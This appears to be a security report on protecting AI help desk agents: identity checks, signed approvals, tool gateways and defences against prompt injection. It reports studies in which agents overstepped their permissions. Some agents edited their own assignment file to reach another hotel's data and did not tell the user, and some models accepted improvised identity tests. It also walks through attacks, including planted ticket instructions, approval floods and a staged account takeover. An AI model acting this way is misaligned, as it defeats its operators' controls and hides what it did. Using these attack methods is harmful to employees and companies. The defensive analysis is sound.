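| Manager's vouching | Someone using the manager's account or phone agreed | Deceiving the manager, or hijacking the manager's account | A wait until the manager is available |
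| Identity document with a face match | The face on camera resembles the document | Forged documents, fake video | A document, a camera and some loss of privacy |
| Appearing in person | The person present matches a photo, or a colleague recognises them | False documents, or an accomplice on the staff | Travel, which may be impractical for remote staff |

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019), by Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues at Google and New York University, provides the best comparative figures. It covers more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts in early 2018. Knowledge checks stopped as few as 10 per cent of the attempts by phishers, who trick people into giving up their passwords and other details. Codes sent by text message stopped 96 per cent of phishing attempts and 76 per cent of targeted attacks, while prompts on the user's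 device stopped 99 and 90 per cent respectively. The figures for targeted attacks are based on only 453 challenges. The attackers faced a login page, whereas a help desk caller can argue, so the ranking of the checks is more likely to apply to help desks than the exact rates.

Asking more questions doesn't make knowledge checks reliable. Google (2015) calculated that an attacker with ten guesses had a 1 per cent chance of answering two questions correctly, but real users remembered both answers only 59 per cent of the time. Many attackers also don't need to guess, because they already have the answers from a leak. Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015), in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, traced much of the questions' weakness to users who gave untruthful answers. A 2016 summary under the same title adds that people find made-up answers much harder to remember.

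An employee number is also a knowledge check. Google lets companies that use its Workspace software accept one as an extra challenge at login, but Google Cloud tells help desks to reject requests backed only by an employee number. At login, the number supplements a password, which a locked-out caller can't provide.

Codes sent by text and calls to a registered number both fail if the mobile carrier transfers the number to an attacker, as Scattered Spider has persuaded carriers to do. SecurityWeek reports that these attacks, known as SIM swaps, were among the complaints the FBI received in 2025. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* advises services to look for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change or a transfer of the number to another carrier, before they send a code. Unlike a code, a call lets the desk say what someone has requested, so the real owner can object. The sound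 of a person's voice does not prove who they are, and NIST's *Change Log* records that the current standard prohibits voice comparison as a biometric check.

Device prompts did best in the Google data, but the simplest kind, where the user only taps "approve", is vulnerable to the repeated prompts that Scattered Spider has used. NIST no longer accepts such approvals and requires the user to copy a code between the device and the login screen. This prevents users from approving a login with a careless tap, but an attacker who phones the user and poses as the help desk can still ask for the code.

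Having a manager vouch for an employee most closely resembles NIST's recovery contacts, except that a recovery contact receives a code and has to get it to the employee. NIST allows up to an extra 24 hours for this. If a company adopts this for managers, a manager who calls the employee's usual number will reach the real person, and the impostor will never receive the code. If the help desk only asks for approval by message, the manager may reply without speaking to the employee.

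A face match compares the person with an identity document, so it identifies the employee only if something also connects the document to the employee. A matching name is weak evidence of this connection, and a photograph taken when the employee was hired is much better. For face recognition, NIST requires measures to detect presentation attacks, such as a mask or a picture held up to the camera. These measures may not detect fake video that an attacker feeds directly into the software.

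Impostors can also turn up in person with false papers. But IDPro, an association for people who work on digital identity, points out that attacks in the physical world are much harder to carry out at scale than attacks on a purely online service. An attacker could try the same story on fifty AI help desks in an afternoon, far more than the number of offices they could visit.

### How the identity should reach the agent

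A strong identity check achieves little if the agent can then act on a different person's account. To prevent this, the identity system should issue a short-lived, digitally signed record of who passed the check. The gateway that handles the model's tool calls keeps this record outside the model. The model's call to the password reset tool has no field for the account. Instead, the gateway verifies the record's signature, reads the name from it and resets only that person's password, so the model can request a reset but can't choose which account it applies to.

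Suppose instead that the tool has a field for an employee number, which the model fills in from the conversation. A caller proves that they are employee 4417, then says that their "other account", 2093, is also locked. The tool checks that account 2093 exists and that the help desk's service account is allowed to reset it, then resets it. Both checks worked correctly, but neither established that the caller was employee 2093. Using an email address instead of a number would cause the same problem, as it did in BodySnatcher.

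*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of removing such a field. Its test agents worked for one hotel but used a login that covered three. At first, the booking tool asked for a hotel's number and checked that the login covered it. A user then asked for another hotel's figures and gave an ordinary business reason. The agent tried to get them in 26 of 41 trials and succeeded every time. The agents that declined were all GPT-5.6 models, so a company that relied on agents to refuse would depend on which model it chose. When the researchers removed the field, the tool never accepted a request for another hotel. A help desk has more at stake, because its service account may cover every employee.

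Removing the field was not enough. In 12 of 56 trials without it, the agent still obtained the other hotel's data by using a command line to alter or replace the file that recorded which hotel it was working for. None of these agents told the user what it had done. Eleven of the 12 ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Opus 5 never did this under the same conditions. The file was plain text, which anyone with access could edit. Baig and colleagues therefore recommend a signed record, which an agent can't forge without the identity provider's private key.

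Developers may have to build this protection themselves. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are permitted. In a demonstration on LangChain, a scripted model output replaced a merchant's payout account with an attacker's, and the toolkit carried out the change because the call was correctly formed. A call with an employee number taken from a conversation would go through for the same reason.

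Many agents start by searching for the customer's record, so it is easy to overlook that finding a record doesn't show that the person asking owns it. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) tests a customer service agent whose actions a second language model reviews. The reviewer's instructions require it to approve searches for a user's ID even before anyone has verified the user, "because that is how we obtain the ID". This is reasonable for a search, but the reviewer must block changes until someone has confirmed the user's identity. It judges whether that has happened from what it has read.

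*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a general rule close to the NCSC's, that the agent should act with the user's permissions instead of its own. Under this rule, a locked-out caller has no permissions until they prove their identity. Until then, the only tools the agent should have for that caller are the identity check and a transfer to a clerk.

Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, built a voice agent for an electricity company. The caller gives an account number, a name and one further detail, and a tool compares them with the records. If the check fails, the tool reports how many attempts remain but not which detail was wrong, and it locks after three failures. No account tool can run until the check succeeds. After that, the tools use the verified account and ignore any account number the model supplies. This goes further than the query-only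 design in *Aegis*, which kept the stored answers from the model.

In 99.0 per cent of the calls, the agents neither used an account tool nor disclosed account details before the check succeeded. That figure includes calls in which nobody passed the check, so it doesn't measure how often the agents identified callers correctly. The tool also accepts weak evidence, since the further detail can be a postcode or the amount of the last bill. An impostor who knew these facts would pass, and the software would then connect the impostor to the victim's account.

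The model must also be unable to declare someone verified. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user was one of their developers. All five replied that they couldn't confirm this. When asked to devise a test, Claude refused, and ChatGPT asked questions but said the answers couldn't prove identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote a test, marked answers prepared from public information, and accepted the user as a developer. Qwen and Mistral added that the verdict gave the user no new access. The study doesn't give success rates, but it shows that a model can improvise an identity check and then accept the result. On a help desk, the damage would depend on whether other software accepted the verdict.

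### A slow takeover

Even a well-built check can fail if the attacker has changed the records it relies on. Suppose an attacker wants the account of Anna Berg, who works in payroll. The help desk sends recovery codes only to contact details on file, but its agent accepts emailed changes to those details as routine.

On day 1, the attacker emails the desk in Berg's name, says that she has married, and asks the desk to change her surname to Lund. On day 5, the attacker opens a second ticket with a new phone number. The agent texts a code to that number, and the attacker sends it back. On day 10, the attacker opens a third ticket to replace Berg's private email address with one in the name Lund, which looks natural after the name change, and confirms it in the same way. On day 14, the attacker writes as "Anna Lund" to report that she is locked out. The agent sends one code to the new number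 and another to the new email address, and the attacker receives both.

The agent followed the desk's rules throughout. The code on day 5 proved that the requester controlled the new number, but nobody had checked that the requester was Berg. The new surname could also help the attacker pass a document check, if an accomplice has a genuine identity card in the name Anna Lund. The accomplice's face would match the card, and the name on it would match the company's record.

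The best time to stop this attack is day 5. NIST treats changing a registered phone number as adding a new means of login. If the account has two-factor login, the requester would first have to log in with both factors, which the attacker can't do. The company should also take names from its personnel system, never from a ticket. These rules would stop an outsider, but perhaps not an attacker who has briefly gained control of Berg's session, for example on an unattended laptop. Three further safeguards would help in that case.

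The first is a waiting period. If a new contact can't receive recovery codes for 30 days and the old one stays in use until then, the codes on day 14 go to Berg's own phone and mailbox. The new number would not work for recovery until day 35. A patient attacker could wait, so the delay is useful mainly because it gives someone time to notice.

Berg can notice the changes only if the company tells her about them. Each change should trigger a notice to the old phone number and mailbox, with a simple way to object. If she has an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing each of three notices, she will notice at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. NIST requires a service to support at least two notification addresses for each account and to use all of them except, in most cases, postal ones. But these are the addresses stored at the time, so once the attacker has replaced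 them all, the notice of the final recovery reaches only the attacker.

The last safeguard is to review recent changes before any recovery. One new phone number is ordinary, but a new name, number and email address within ten days, followed by a lockout, should send the request to a clerk. The clerk should then require a stronger check, such as a visit or a video call in which the caller is compared with Berg's photo from when she was hired. As with the Clorox calls, ordinary software has to count the changes, because an agent that starts each ticket afresh will miss the pattern. NIST requires services to record when someone adds or replaces a means of login, and recommends recording the device and network address as well. The company only has to keep the same history for names and contact details.

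### What strict checks cost honest users

The main objection to strict recovery is that it locks out legitimate users, but in the study by Doerfler and colleagues it delayed many of them and kept few out for long. Google (2019) reported an experiment in which 38 per cent of users did not have access to their phone when challenged, and another 34 per cent could not recall their secondary email address. In the Doerfler study, legitimate users passed individual challenges only 13 to 64 per cent of the time, depending on the type, and 52 per cent failed to sign in at first. But more than 97 per cent got into their accounts within a short period, about the same as with a password alone.

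Google sells security keys and business accounts, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how often its own checks frustrate customers. The figures are several years old and come from consumer accounts. Employees may pass such checks more often, since many carry a work phone and have a manager or colleague who knows them, or less often if they lose a laptop bag containing every device they have enrolled.

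A company can make account recovery both safer and easier for honest users by replacing security questions with codes sent by text or email. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* reports that 81 per cent of users succeeded with a texted code and 75 per cent with an emailed one. With security questions, success ranged from 61 per cent for English-speaking users in the United States to 44 per cent for French speakers in France.

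Requiring two recovery methods makes locked-out employees more likely to fail to regain access, but registering a third method in advance reduces that risk. Suppose each method works for 80 per cent of locked-out employees, independently of the others. An employee who has set up two methods and needs both will succeed 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the time. An employee who has set up three and needs any two will succeed 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or about 90 per cent, of the time. The gain will be smaller in practice because methods often fail together, as when a thief takes a bag that holds both the phone and the printed code. It still makes sense for a company to have new staff register a third method in their first week, when the company has just checked who they are.

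Some employees will have lost every usual way to prove who they are. On the discussion website Reddit, according to IDPro, a user who has lost the password, the second factor and the backup codes loses the account for good. An employer can't accept that outcome, because the person has to work. It needs a last resort, such as an office visit or repeating the identity check done at hiring. In the meantime, it can lend the employee a computer with limited access.

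The fallback check has to be at least as strict as the checks it replaces, or attackers will fail the others on purpose to reach it. At Google, according to Doerfler and colleagues, someone who fails a challenge can't choose one from a weaker class, even though this may lock out a real user until they get back to a trusted device or network. An AI help desk agent needs the same restriction, enforced in its gateway. Employees and impostors alike will give plausible reasons for not being able to receive a code, and an agent free to choose the next check might well offer a weaker one, such as asking for a pet's name.

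## Checking that the action was approved

Someone who has passed every identity check may still ask for something they have no right to. Most of what the model reads about approvals is only a claim, so the tool gateway should check records to decide whether the action is authorized.

### The gateway's rule

When the model calls a tool that would change something, the gateway should run the call only if it meets four conditions:

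1. The call matches an item in the service catalogue.
2. The requester is entitled to ask for that item.
3. A valid approver, who is not the requester, has approved this exact action.
4. The approval has not expired, and nobody has used it before.

The gateway checks the first two against the catalogue and the personnel system, and the other two against a stored approval record. If any condition fails, it blocks the call, however convincing the ticket is. Some items, such as a replacement mouse, need no approver, but only the catalogue should be able to waive approval.

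*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a gateway of this kind, called FORGE. Its rules are short logical statements, such as one requiring it to deny a protected call if no approval exists. In one test, a team of AI agents needed a supervisor's approval before looking up drug labels in a US government database. With only written instructions, the agents made 40 unauthorized lookups and broke the rule in all 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. When blocked, an agent would register for approval and then try again. The test shows that code can force an agent to get approval first, but not that the supervisor would have refused an improper request.

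### A contractor asks for an administrator role

Suppose Tom Reyes, a contractor, is moving a company's payroll system to new servers. On 7 December he asks the help desk agent for the administrator role on the payroll test server for two weeks. The catalogue has an item for temporary server roles, which contractors may request for up to 14 days if the server's owner approves. The owner is Priya Nair. The agent fills in the form and calls the tool, and the gateway holds the call and sends Nair a description of it. When she approves, her phone signs this record:

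| Field | Value | What the gateway checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 3051 | The call belongs to this ticket |
| Requester | Tom Reyes, taken from his login | He may request this item |
| Approver | Priya Nair | The catalogue names her as the server's owner, and she is not the requester |
| Action | Add a role to an account | The call does the same |
| Target | Reyes's account on the payroll test server | The call has the same target |
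| Parameters | Administrator role, 14 days | The call has the same values |
| Expiry | 9 December, 17:00 | That time has not passed |
| Single-use number | A long random number | No earlier call has used it |
| Signature | Made with a key on Nair's phone | It matches Nair's key and every field above |

The expiry limits when the gateway may use the approval. The parameters separately set how long Reyes keeps the role, and software has to remove the role when the 14 days end.

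In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built and tested a gateway that works in much the same way. It puts the tool call into a standard form and computes a digest of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes. The approver's phone signs the digest with a passkey, a login key that stays on the device. The gateway then runs the call it stored, and refuses if the agent resubmits the call with different values. European payment rules set a precedent by requiring the code that confirms an online payment to be tied to the amount and the payee, so that changing either makes the code invalid.

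### Three false approvals

An attacker who wants the administrator role might add a comment to the ticket, falsely claiming that Nair consented. The comment may fool the model, but the gateway doesn't read comments. It checks for a record signed by Nair, which the attacker can't produce without her phone.

A real approval for a lesser role is more dangerous because the signature is valid. Suppose Nair approves read-only access, and a planted instruction then gets the agent to request the administrator role on the same ticket. The requester, approver and server all match, but the role in the parameters doesn't, so the gateway refuses the call. If the record showed only "ticket 3051: approved", the gateway would let the call through.

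An attacker could also reuse an old approval. A record from June would have expired, but suppose Nair approves the role for Reyes on 7 December, the gateway grants it, and she has it removed the next morning because Reyes has left the project. The record is still in date until the following evening, and every field matches a second call, so only the single-use number stops that call. The gateway has to mark the number as used in the same step that releases the call, or two calls sent at the same moment could both succeed.

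*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such rules, includes single-use permits, each tied to one exact call, with a mathematical proof that no protected call can run without a permit. The permit is used up even if the tool fails. This is the safe choice because a tool may report an error after making the change, but it means the approver can get a second request for the same action after a network fault.

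In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, attackers changed the action after approval or reused an old approval. Both attacks succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session, and never when it was tied to the exact action. These results are predictable from the design, so the researchers' audit of ten existing toolkits and other programs for running agents is more informative. By the researchers' reading, none produces a signed approval that an outsider could verify. They could test how firmly approvals were tied to actions in eight approval mechanisms, and four allowed the action to be changed after approval. In LangGraph, for example, a bare "approve" runs the action with whatever values are stored at that moment, so anyone who can alter those values can alter the action. A company that builds its help desk agent with one of these toolkits has to add signed approvals itself.

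### An approver who believes the story

The record's fields don't protect against Nair being deceived. An attacker who controls Reyes's account can request the role and give a believable reason, and Nair may approve the request. Because her signature is genuine and the values match, the gateway works as designed and grants the attacker the role.

The approver can be deceived about the action or the reason for it. Good design can largely prevent deception about the action. If the model writes the message Nair sees, it might describe the request as "access to finish the migration" and leave out the word "administrator". Kodathala and colleagues tested this problem with 15 language models acting as approvers. In one case, the agent was supposed to email a report to the user's boss but secretly copied in a stranger. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which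 didn't mention the stranger, and all 15 refused it when they saw a card that the gateway had generated from the call. Across 23 attacks, using the card raised the share that the models caught from 30 to 98 per cent. The models also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests shown on the card, but only 2 per cent when refusals caused by placeholder text in the test emails are excluded.

The study tested only models and simulated approvers with assumed habits, not people. One simulated approver was set to trust the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. Attacks on that approver succeeded 54 per cent of the time even with the gateway's card, because the card also included the explanation. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5 per cent. A help desk has good reason to leave the agent's explanation off the card, or at least to put it below the facts.

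Even an accurate card doesn't show whether the reason for a request is true. It shows Nair that Reyes's account will get the administrator role, but not who is using the account or why. To find out, she has to check outside the ticket, for example by calling Reyes's manager on a number from the staff directory. The company can also require a second approver for powerful roles. If each approver independently believed one false story in ten, only one in a hundred would get past both. The real gain is smaller, because a story that convinces one person will often convince another, and the second approver may rely on the first.

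### Keeping the requester and approver apart

The gateway can easily check that two names differ, but both may belong to the same person. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner. In another case, two agents suspected that a message was fraudulent and checked with the owner through a chat account that the attacker might already have controlled.

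Kodathala and colleagues also describe an attack in which the attacker registers a passkey for an approver who doesn't have one yet, and then approves their own requests. A help desk is unusually exposed to this because it replaces lost passkeys. An attacker who persuades the desk to reset Nair's login can then approve every request for her servers. For a few days after such a reset, the gateway should send approval requests to another owner, or require Nair to confirm in person that she made the change.

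The list of approvers needs the same protection as the approvals. In Jira Service Management, a clerk who can't skip an approval may still be able to change who gives it. The gateway should take the approver from the catalogue and ignore any name on the ticket. Before going on holiday, Nair should name her stand-in through the personnel system, because a comment naming one is easy to forge.

### Permissions no wider than the task

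The gateway can only check calls that pass through it. If the agent can also use a powerful shared account another way, such as through a command line, the rule protects very little. FORGE has the same limit and provides no guarantee for actions that bypass the calls it monitors.

Limiting the agent to the requester's own permissions, following the NCSC's rule, is safer, but those permissions are sometimes far too broad. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), a proposal from Alphabet's security staff for controlling access by people and AI agents, warns of "ambient authority", in which an agent receives all of its human user's permissions, often more than that person needs. In AppOmni's demonstration, agents that only had to sort a ticket could use the administrator's full permissions.

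The agent should therefore have only the permissions that both the requester and the task have:

agent's permissions = requester's permissions ∩ task's permissions

ServiceNow's role masking works this way. The formula can't cover the final step of an access request, because Reyes has no right to make himself an administrator. Separate software needs that right. It should accept only requests that come from the gateway with a valid approval record, and it should be able to assign only the roles in the catalogue. The model never holds the permission, so nobody can persuade the model to use it.

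### Workflows the model can start but not alter

A catalogue item can have a fixed workflow, a sequence of steps that ordinary software carries out. For a server role, the software might check the requester's contract, get the owner's approval, assign the role, notify both people and set a date for removal. The model chooses the item and fills in the form, but it can't skip the approval or change the order of the steps.

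*PolicyGuide* tested a looser version in August 2026. Its system turns a company's written policy into a map of steps, and a second language model, the verifier, tracks each request's progress and gives the agent the next step. The verifier accepts facts about eligibility only when a tool has confirmed them, not on the customer's word. The test used simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. The share of tasks the agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 42 to 62 per cent on average. Most of the gain came from the telephone tasks, which have the longest procedures; there the share rose from 19 to 61 per cent.

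The same study ran CRAFT's manipulative customers against GPT-5.4 on 20 airline tasks, four times each. The agent took a forbidden action in 20.0 per cent of attempts with no guard, 12.5 per cent with a guard that checked only the final action, and 8.7 per cent with *PolicyGuide*. Those rates are about 16, 10 and 7 of the 80 attempts, so the two guards differ by only three attempts.

An 8.7 per cent success rate would be too high for granting administrator roles. The verifier's design explains why some attempts succeed. It is a language model and can misjudge a step. It blocks the first unauthorized change after each customer message but then lets the agent continue, so the call goes through if the agent immediately repeats it. The call also goes through if the verifier crashes. The researchers write that the verifier "should not be the sole control for high-stakes actions". A gateway for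 access requests should keep refusing a blocked call when the agent repeats it, and should refuse all calls while the check is unavailable.

Putting the workflow map in the agent's instructions does not replace the verifier. With the map but no verifier, the agent's consistency rose only slightly on the airline and telephone tasks and fell from 57.5 to 35.0 per cent on the shop tasks.

Blocking a bad step can also help an agent complete its task correctly. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on the same kind of airline tasks, and the average success rate rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent because blocked agents received an explanation and often corrected themselves. However, some of FORGE's airline rules depended on the reason a customer gave for cancelling. Even if software enforces such a rule perfectly, a customer can get around it by lying. If a help desk rule admits "contractors on the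 payroll project", the software should look up the requester's project in the personnel system, not in the ticket.

### Keeping untrusted text out of tool calls

An attacker may try to change what the agent asks for before anyone approves it. Suppose Reyes is honest and attaches his work order, but someone has hidden an instruction in it for the agent to request the role on the live payroll server instead. Nair might not notice the different server name.

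CaMeL, a design published in 2025, is meant to stop such text from steering the agent. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how CaMeL works. One language model sees only the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, but can't give instructions to the first. Ordinary code runs the plan and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks the values and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

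In Reyes's case, the planning model never receives the work order. The second model might read it to find the end date of his contract. If the hidden text makes the second model return the name of the live server, that name carries a label showing it came from an attachment, and the policy can block any server, role or account name with such a label.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a test of whether planted instructions can divert an agent from its user's task. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without CaMeL. A later system, described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), performs about as well without separating the planner from the reader. The only attack counted as a success against it barely qualified, because the agent booked the right hotel and merely quoted reviews that mentioned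 the attacker's hotel.

Palumbo and colleagues found a much larger drop in completed tasks when they ran two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. A strict policy, which blocks important actions once the agent has read untrusted text, cut successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.6 per cent, but it also cut completed ordinary tasks from 83.7 to 33.2 per cent. Their own policy checks where each value came from and whether the user asked for the action. Under this policy, 0.9 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5 per cent of ordinary tasks. A help desk agent has to read untrusted text in nearly every ticket, so the strict policy would stop most of its work. Checking individual values suits a help desk better, and fewer tasks may be lost than in AgentDojo because a catalogue form already limits what each value can be.

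These designs have two gaps on a help desk. They treat the user's request as trusted, but the requester may be the attacker. If Reyes is dishonest, CaMeL's protection against other people's text doesn't help the company. Untrusted text can also influence which planned steps the agent takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, calls this branch steering. If the plan is to grant the role when the owner has agreed and to ask otherwise, a false comment that the owner agreed can get the role granted without adding a step to the plan. To prevent this, the policy has to accept the owner's consent only from the approval system, so an approval record is again needed.

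### Finished standards and proposals

Several finished standards cover parts of this, so a company doesn't have to invent all of it. WebAuthn, from the web standards body W3C, defines how a passkey signs. OAuth, the standard behind the token that Okta's testers stole, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). A 2023 IETF extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a permission describe a particular action in detail, such as one role on one server. Older OAuth permissions were usually broad. In 2021 the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for login standards, finished a specification for asking people to approve, on their own device, a request that began somewhere else. None of these was written for AI agents, and the company or its vendor has to combine them into an approval record.

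Work specific to agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST was still asking companies which standards existed and how they might need to change, in a concept paper titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). NIST has since written, in a blog series that includes October's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them, and that existing ways of delegating access can serve many uses. Unlike NIST's login guidelines, the concept paper and blog posts don't set requirements.

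In a reply to NIST in March, a community group of the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the identity systems that agents depend on as "still maturing". The group's white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, finds that today's frameworks can handle simple uses of agents but lists delegated authority among the open long-term questions. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) is voluntary industry guidance.

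*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a more specific design, in which a person signs a "mandate" that lists what an agent may do, where, until when, and which actions need fresh human approval. Each later request shows whether the agent is acting within its mandate or a person has approved that particular action. The difference would matter for Reyes, since a general mandate to handle access requests shouldn't be enough for an administrator role. The proposal builds on existing standards, WebAuthn and Rich Authorization Requests, but is not a standard itself. Nor is an "IETF draft" that a vendor claims to follow, since anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months unless renewed.

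### Odd requests, delay and tired approvers

The gateway's rule works only for requests that the company has foreseen. If Reyes needs a role that isn't in the catalogue, the gateway must refuse, and a clerk has to handle the request. Attackers can exploit this by wording a request so that it fits no item and reaches a clerk with wider powers. Requests handled by a clerk therefore need an approval record too. A catch-all item called "other request" would be worse if its tool accepted any action, because every call would then match the catalogue. It is safer if such an item can only open a ticket, and if the company adds a specific item when people keep making the same request.

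Waiting for an approver delays even routine requests. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that reduces the disruption by storing the complete call, giving the agent an estimate of the wait, and letting it work on something else. After approval, the stored call resumes unchanged. Reyes still has to wait for Nair, but other tickets don't. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reason and can pass it on to the requester. This helps an honest requester, but an impostor could use the reason to improve the next attempt, so for powerful roles it should go to the requester's manager instead.

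The most serious drawback is approval fatigue, when people receive so many requests that they approve them without reading. An owner who sees 200 proper requests for every false one learns that approving is almost always right. An attacker who controls an agent can make this worse by sending many requests at once. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on such floods in any of the seven toolkits where they could measure this. In five of them, a single model step produced 20 pending approvals.

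Their own gateway allows one pending request per session and three per approver, and locks out a requester after three refusals. With these limits, flooding a simulated approver with requests succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with every time without them. The exact rates depend on assumptions about how often people overlook things. If an approver accepts three requests in ten without reading them, the chance that at least one of three false requests gets through is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, which may be why the limits help only partly.

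An "allow similar requests" button reduces the number of prompts, but one careless approval then also covers later requests. In the simulations, this raised the success rate of one attack on a careless approver from 30 to 70 per cent. It is better to have the catalogue approve low-risk items automatically, so that people review only the rest. The gateway then has to assess small requests together, or an attacker will split a large request into small ones to avoid review. Five minor roles, each harmless enough for automatic approval, may together give someone control of a server. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway requires a new approval after five changes in ten minutes. An attacker could spread the changes over a week, so a help desk should count them over a much longer period.

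### The case for the model's judgement

Fixed rules are weak because they allow whatever the people who wrote them failed to forbid. Valente and Zalewski argue that such rules can't capture how a modern company works, and that people are too slow to supervise agents that act at machine speed. *Beyond Zero*, published in May 2026, keeps fixed rules as a "floor" and adds AI reasoning on top. For each action on each resource, the system considers the person's job, current assignments and recent behaviour, and the sensitivity of the data. It can then allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge, such as asking for a reason, a security key touch, a selfie or approval from a manager or the data's owner.

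In one example, an attacker buys a contractor's stolen login and starts opening documents unrelated to the contractor's work. An ordinary check would let the attacker in because the login is valid, but the system detects the mismatch and requires approval from the documents' owner. In another, a sales agent tries to open a confidential strategy document. The person who prompted the agent must first confirm that they intended this, then get approval from the team that owns the data. If the person fails these challenges and a closer look at their activity confirms the suspicion, the system cuts off their access.

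This could catch some attacks that the approval record can't. If someone in a different country used Reyes's account to request three roles in an hour, the gateway's rule would treat them as three well-formed requests, while a model might flag them as theft. But a well-prepared attacker would choose Reyes because his work on the payroll servers makes the request look normal. *Beyond Zero* sets out a vision and reports no tests, so there is no evidence of how many attacks the model would catch or how many honest employees it would interrupt.

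Other evidence supports giving models a larger role. The 15 models caught 98 per cent of attacks when given an accurate card. Models also don't get tired, and a human owner with 40 requests to read in a morning might well do worse. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and a real attacker could practise against the same model until an attack got through. Models can also help with requests that no rule covers. Some systems have a model write a new policy for each task, which is more flexible than FORGE's fixed rules, but Palumbo and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees such a policy reflects what the user wanted.

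How much to trust the model's judgement depends on whether it can only make approval harder or can also make it easier. If the model can only refuse a request or add a check, a mistake delays an honest requester, and an attacker who fools it still needs a valid approval record. If it can waive a check, an attacker who fools it removes that protection. Valente and Zalewski expect mature systems to waive some checks, for example by skipping the security key for someone who appears at the usual hour in the usual place. The Instagram attackers used a VPN to appear to be in the right place. For a software licence or a shared calendar, a company might reasonably accept that risk to save time. For an administrator role on a payroll server, the model should be able to stop the request or send it to Nair with a warning, but not to approve it in her place.
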